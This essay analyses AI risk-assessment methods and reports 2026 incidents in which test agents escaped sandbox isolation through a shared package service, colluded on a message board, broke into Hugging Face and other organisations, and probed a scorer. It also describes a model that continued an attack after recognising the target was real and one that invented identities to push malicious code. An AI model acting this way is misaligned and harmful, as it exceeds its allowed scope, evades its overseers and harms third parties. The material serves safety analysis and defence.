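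If the AI company listed waterworks as an application, Khlaaf's method would probably find the faulty routine faster than PRA for AI, because the assessor would already be thinking about pumps. But a company that sells a coding assistant might list only software development, and the assistant's code would then leave the declared domain through the build service. A careful team might still catch this, because Khlaaf wants assessors to ask how a system could escape its intended limits.

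Touzet and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations model risk, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Earlier examples of such requirements include the rule that no single failure may cause the loss of an aircraft, and the fire barriers required after Browns Ferry. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI. In one possible arrangement, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

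They also want the probabilities to follow from the scenarios. They think published work on AI usually either describes a path to harm or estimates numbers, and often ignores how one event changes the probability of another. The table of risk levels in PRA for AI cannot correct this mistake. If an assessor treats the 300 utilities as unrelated, their simultaneous failure will look almost impossible, and the assessor will put it in the wrong band.

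The evidence that these methods work on AI is still thin:

| Proposal | Evidence when published |
|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Reviews by specialists and first user tests of an early spreadsheet, with case studies planned |
| Operating domains | Three example entries in a hazard table |
| Five-industry survey | Practice in other industries, used to support a blueprint for AI |

The specialists who reviewed PRA for AI liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and traces them in both directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Wisakanto and colleagues compared their approach with benchmarks, safety cases and other methods, and rated PRA "high" for coverage of threats to society. They were judging their own method, though they also rated it "low" for objectivity. A fairer test would have several teams assess the same AI system separately, as in the ammonia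 exercise.

The safety gains in other industries that use risk modelling are encouraging, but it is unclear how much came from modelling rather than from better equipment, training and regulation. Touzet and colleagues claim only that modelling contributed.

### Can anyone put numbers on a neural network?

A nuclear PRA begins with pumps and valves whose failure rates engineers can look up. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, does not divide into parts like these. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, and can rarely explain why it produced a particular answer. Khlaaf argues that fault trees and FMEA do not suit AI because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random, whereas software fails because of its design.

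Wisakanto and colleagues agree that a neural network cannot be taken apart in this way, and instead divide up the path from the system to the harm. In the water example, four of the five estimates are about the reviewer, the utility, its equipment and the people who drink the water. The AI developer could estimate the remaining one by giving the assistant a thousand similar tasks and counting the faulty routines, just as engineers count failures to find out how reliable a pump is.

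This reply works well for ordinary mistakes, as long as the tests resemble real use. But a new version of the assistant may make different mistakes, whereas a pump of the same type will probably behave much the same next year. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore tell organisations to decide in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or the discovery of a new way to misuse the model.

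AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, are harder to assess than equipment such as pumps because they may look for ways around obstacles to finish a task. In 2026, some agents under test reached outside systems. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Suppose an agent faces four safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts. But if the agent can work out a way past all four in one attempt in 10,000, they fail together about 10,000 times as often. The agent is then a common cause of all four failures, and testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this.

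Testing can also make the problem harder to see. A former ExxonMobil engineer makes this point in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop companies from building AI that is smarter than people. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Developers sometimes place a model in a simulated situation where it has a reason to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass that test, the engineer warns, they may teach it to hide the behaviour. That would lower the measured failure rate without reducing the danger.

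PRA for AI addresses incomplete hazard identification in several ways. In bottleneck analysis, assessors consider the highest level of capability a system could plausibly reach as well as what it has done so far. The framework's operators include attackers who exploit weaknesses and models whose goals differ from their users'. Assessors can also inspect the inside of a model and leave a margin for surprises. These steps are useful but still depend on people imagining what the system might do. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method fully deals with unknown unknowns.

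Touzet and colleagues suggest that fixed requirements can help here even when nobody understands the model. If the waterworks installed a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, no coding mistake, cyberattack or deliberate choice by an AI agent could cause the accident. For other hazards, such as large-scale manipulation, there may be no equivalent safeguard. Touzet and colleagues therefore also call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

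### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the numbers in an AI risk assessment come from judgement. If each of the five estimates for the water accident could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 3⁵ = 243 in either direction. The chance of a fatal accident at one utility could then be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 100, and its risk level anywhere from 0 to 3.

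In PRA for AI, assessors estimate risk using wide bands with familiar reference points. They write down their assumptions and make their first estimates separately. If the results differ greatly, they compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

Keeping the highest estimate protects against underestimation, but it can make the result depend on the most pessimistic member of the team. That person may be wrong, or may be the only one to have included a real cause, as with the highest estimate in the ammonia exercise. A written record of the reasoning would help a reviewer judge which is true, and this is probably the method's greatest advantage over an unexplained score.

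Written examples can also narrow people's thinking. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the workbook's categories and examples, much as readers of the shortened fault tree for a car relied on the branches they could see. Here too, listing their own hazards before reading the workbook's would help assessors.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that rough estimates are better than none, and that waiting for data could mean waiting until the catastrophe happens. For very large disasters, even a rough estimate may be enough to justify a decision. A 1-in-10,000 chance of 500 million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, and a chance a hundred times smaller still means 500, either of which would justify an expensive safeguard.

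This argument is little help in choosing between two safeguards that differ by a factor of three. It can also apply to too many scenarios. Almost any catastrophe that assessors can describe gets at least a 6 for the most severe harm, unless they can show that it is practically impossible. If they list dozens of such scenarios, they cannot tell from the scores alone which to deal with first.

Companies in other industries usually estimate risk both before and after safeguards. The MIRI essay, published in December 2025, calls the second figure residual risk, and its writer knew of no major AI developer that had published a similar estimate. Without that figure, outsiders can learn from a framework which safeguards a company uses, but not how much risk the company thinks remains.

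The essay is much more pessimistic about risk assessment than PRA for AI is. It concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, because refineries have years of accident data and detailed models of their equipment, while AI developers have test scores. This lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise probability of human extinction, but a weaker objection to estimating the risk from a coding assistant, where most of the steps involve familiar things.

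### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The writer divides this main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One common type for AI is an inability argument, which uses test results to show that a model lacks a skill it would need to cause a given harm.

The developer of the coding assistant might argue that it is safe to use in a programmer's editor because it has no direct connection to industrial equipment, a person reviews every change, and it performs well on tests of secure programming. All three claims could be true, and the water accident could still happen. The argument covers only the assistant's use in the editor, not what the build service and its customers do with the code.

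Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people may choose a setting narrower than the system's real one because they want to make a convincing case. Hazards outside that setting are then excluded from the assessment without anyone having to show that they are rare or mild. Classifying Swissair's entertainment network as "non-essential" had a similar effect.

Safety cases have also failed in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had left many hazards unresolved. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to encourage their writers to look for danger.

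One advantage of a stated scope is that a regulator can see it and object. If the developer has to write "for use in a programmer's editor", a reviewer can ask what happens to the code afterwards. A PRA can also have a narrow scope, as studies limited to one reactor did before Fukushima. The main difference is that someone writing a safety case starts by looking for reasons to believe the system is safe, while someone building a risk model starts by looking for ways it could cause harm.

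Touzet and colleagues would use both a risk model and a safety case, with the model supplying evidence for the case. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly suggest that the hazards identified through PRA for AI should determine which scenarios a safety case must cover. The coding assistant's developer would then have to add a claim to the safety case about where the assistant's code goes after it leaves the build service. Only the build service and its customers could provide the evidence for that claim.

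## AI agent tests that reached outside systems, 2026

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computers. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent must find a piece of secret information (the flag) on a simulated network. For these tests, developers switch off some of the safeguards that their public products have, to measure the most the model can do. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

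In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations during tests. A test environment is a peripheral system, like the washroom pipe in the two-pump plant. Customers never use it and it has no assigned role in protecting outsiders, but a failure there can still harm outsiders. The tests were meant to make AI safer, just as the sprinklers that could flood the Kewaunee plant were meant to put out fires.

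### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

The sandboxes were also supposed to isolate agents from one another, but many agents used the same package service, which connected the sandboxes much as shared exhaust pipes had connected Units 3 and 4 at Fukushima. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

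| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test, but they decide it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service fails under heavy agent activity; staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and rebuild it |
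| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

The agents took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They also used accounts on other services and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

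Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. That was 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 55 days after they first had it.

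OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. They were discussed at about 47 times the rate of the other 700. The test designers had not meant to include impossible tasks. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent.

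OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main motive.

METR's investigation was valuable but limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period 7–13 July and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response.

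### The tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six runs had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. All six involved test environments operated by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

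In four runs, an agent using the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website name matched the fictional target's. The agent extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the agent then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

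The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning but kept going. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly dismissed it. The research model stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic noted that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 23 and 24 July. By 30 July it had made contact with two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

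OpenAI (2026) said in a separate statement on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional name matched a real one. The next day Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had breached a company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google had known since July but told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said disclosure had not been necessary because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

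### Where the boundaries were

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It relied on instructions to keep their attacks inside the simulated network. From 25 to 28 July, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

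EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes this kind of out-of-scope behaviour from an escape. The next table shows how the boundaries differed.

| Test | Boundary that people relied on | Who was responsible for it | Where the harm landed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, July | Sandboxes without direct internet access | OpenAI | Hugging Face, accounts on other services, OpenAI itself | 11 days from renewed internet access to the alert that led to containment |
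| Anthropic models at Irregular | No internet access | Irregular and Anthropic | Three organisations | About three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | No internet access | Irregular | One website | OpenAI gave no starting date; Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta model at Irregular | No internet access | Irregular, according to Meta | One company | Not stated |
| Google model at Irregular | Attacks limited to simulated companies | Google's reported statements do not settle this | Three companies; Google says it did no harm | About two months, if Google learned of it in July |
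| AISI | Instructions about which systems to attack | AISI | Real people and projects approached, with no known harm | Three days |

AISI's agents took about one unsanctioned action for every six attempts, while Anthropic found harmful access in one in 23,500 runs. The rates are not directly comparable because AISI counted minor actions as well as serious ones and gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total included many runs with working isolation.

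Even at Anthropic's low rate, harm becomes likely if developers run enough tests. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release. If 5,000 runs each had an independent chance of 1 in 23,500, the chance of at least one harmful intrusion would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19%.

A trial of 100 runs would have only a 0.4% chance of revealing the problem. The real risk probably varies by scenario, since four of Anthropic's six runs used the same one. Either way, it would be a serious mistake to screen out the hazard because it was rare in a single run.

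People outside the companies have since found more incidents. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool. The edits appear to have begun almost five months earlier, on 12 May. *The New York Times* reported on 9 or 10 October that Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. The department did not process them. Any count of such incidents therefore depends on which organizations have searched their records.

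### What the developers had considered beforehand

The developers' published frameworks concentrated on much larger disasters. Breaking into a few organisations during a test would fall below the harm thresholds in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, even if someone had thought it likely.

OpenAI's engineers had identified unauthorized network access as a hazard. Their controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and prohibited connections, and to keep agents' network activity visible. They had also tested the sandbox, but in PRA terms they missed a propagation path. They did not anticipate that agents would find unknown flaws in the package service and work together through it.

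Anthropic's explanation more closely fits a hazard judged too mild to matter. It wrote in July that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", because nothing inside it is real, and that it needed to change how it modelled such threats. Judging the risk by the test's contents overlooks what the test could reach. Irregular had also considered that a fictional company might share its name with a real one. It writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff normally check for this but missed the match because the real website was little known.

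AISI knowingly accepted the risk of internet access to make its test realistic. According to OpenAI, the instructions named some systems as out of bounds but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI identified this omission as a possible cause.

All of these explanations were given after the incidents, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular cites an earlier estimate of how often an agent might reach a real system. A hazard log dated before the tests would be better evidence of what each organisation had considered. This is also why nuclear analysts have to record their reasons for screening out a hazard.

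### Was Irregular a common cause?

A contractor that serves several developers can be a common cause of failure. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance each year of having a badly isolated test. If they use four unrelated contractors, the chance that all four have one in the same year is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. If they share one contractor whose mistake affects every customer, that chance is 5%.

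| Arrangement | At least one developer affected | All four affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate contractors | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 0.2 |
| One shared contractor | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |

Sharing a contractor makes a trouble-free year more likely in this example, but any failure then affects everyone. Sharing can also speed up the response. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

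There is strong evidence that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases had a common cause. All three developers described unintended internet access in an Irregular test, and Irregular confirmed that the same matching name had affected several customers. Google's cases also happened in an Irregular test, but the published details do not show whether they had the same cause. Irregular had no reported part in the Hugging Face or AISI incidents, so replacing Irregular would not have prevented them.

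Irregular said that the public disclosures all referred to one underlying issue from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular also said in August that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google did not confirm its cases until September.

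Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections before testing and read the records more thoroughly afterwards, so it would be unfair to put all the blame on Irregular. Anthropic treated the fixes as its own responsibility. If each company assumes that the other has checked the isolation, neither may check it.

### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports a temporary halt in training. Anthropic promised to monitor test records continuously and check contractors more strictly.

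OpenAI stopped the test involved in the Hugging Face breach and restricted access to the main model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The company introduced several lasting requirements:

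- High-risk code must run in a virtual machine with two separate layers of network isolation, so that one failure does not open a route to the internet.
- Shared services must not provide a less protected way out. OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the incident happened.
- Automatic monitors must read the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests and during training that uses tools.
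- After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June, staff saw an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Faster detection alone would not have changed that decision, but the 30-minute rule might have, because it makes stopping the default. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it tested them after improving them with knowledge of the incident.

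False alarms could undermine this rule. Irregular points out that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers, so ordinary monitors flag much of their legitimate work. Suppose one run in 10,000 reaches a real system, and a monitor flags 95% of such runs and 5% of harmless ones. Staff would receive about 500 false alarms for each real case, and checking them at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours. An alarm for any traffic leaving the test network would be more useful, because it would not depend on judging whether an attack was part of the exercise.

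Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name and promised more manual review and repeated checks of fictional names. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and stopping conditions. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

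In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases come before frontier training runs. The Hugging Face timeline supports this proposal. The agents first left notes for one another during training, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model, so a safety case required only before release would not have covered it.

A safety case at that stage would be difficult to write because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It would have to rely mainly on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run. It could also repeat the original mistake of overlooking an indirect connection. In April, OpenAI could have used sandbox tests to support a claim that its agents had no direct internet access, and the package service would still have connected them to the internet. Reviewers would need to ask what every shared service could reach.

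### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Some people think the incidents call for better security practice, not a new risk method. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' goals. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not with stronger models. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and weak monitoring at OpenAI.

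For the Irregular tests, this interpretation is mostly right. Simply checking whether a test machine could reach the internet would have exposed the error before any agent started work. Existing methods also cover the false instruction that there was no internet access. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if a controller receives wrong information, as with the tank sensor that kept repeating an old reading. In these tests, an agent could attack a real company while treating it as part of the exercise.

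But the same configuration error would have been almost harmless with a model too weak to break into anything. As models improve, a lost boundary becomes more likely to lead to harm, even if engineers make no more mistakes than before. A test environment that was safe enough for last year's model therefore needs a new assessment for this year's, which engineers at Anthropic and Irregular could do with familiar methods.

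The Hugging Face breach fits the ordinary explanation less well. OpenAI had configured the sandboxes to have no direct internet access, and its agents found previously unknown flaws in software they were allowed to use, so the settings would probably have passed an inspection. Not acting on the warnings in May and June was a conventional monitoring failure, and a response could have prevented the breach. However, staff had to recognise that agents in supposedly separate tests were cooperating, and a risk model that treated every sandbox as independent would have given them no reason to look for that.
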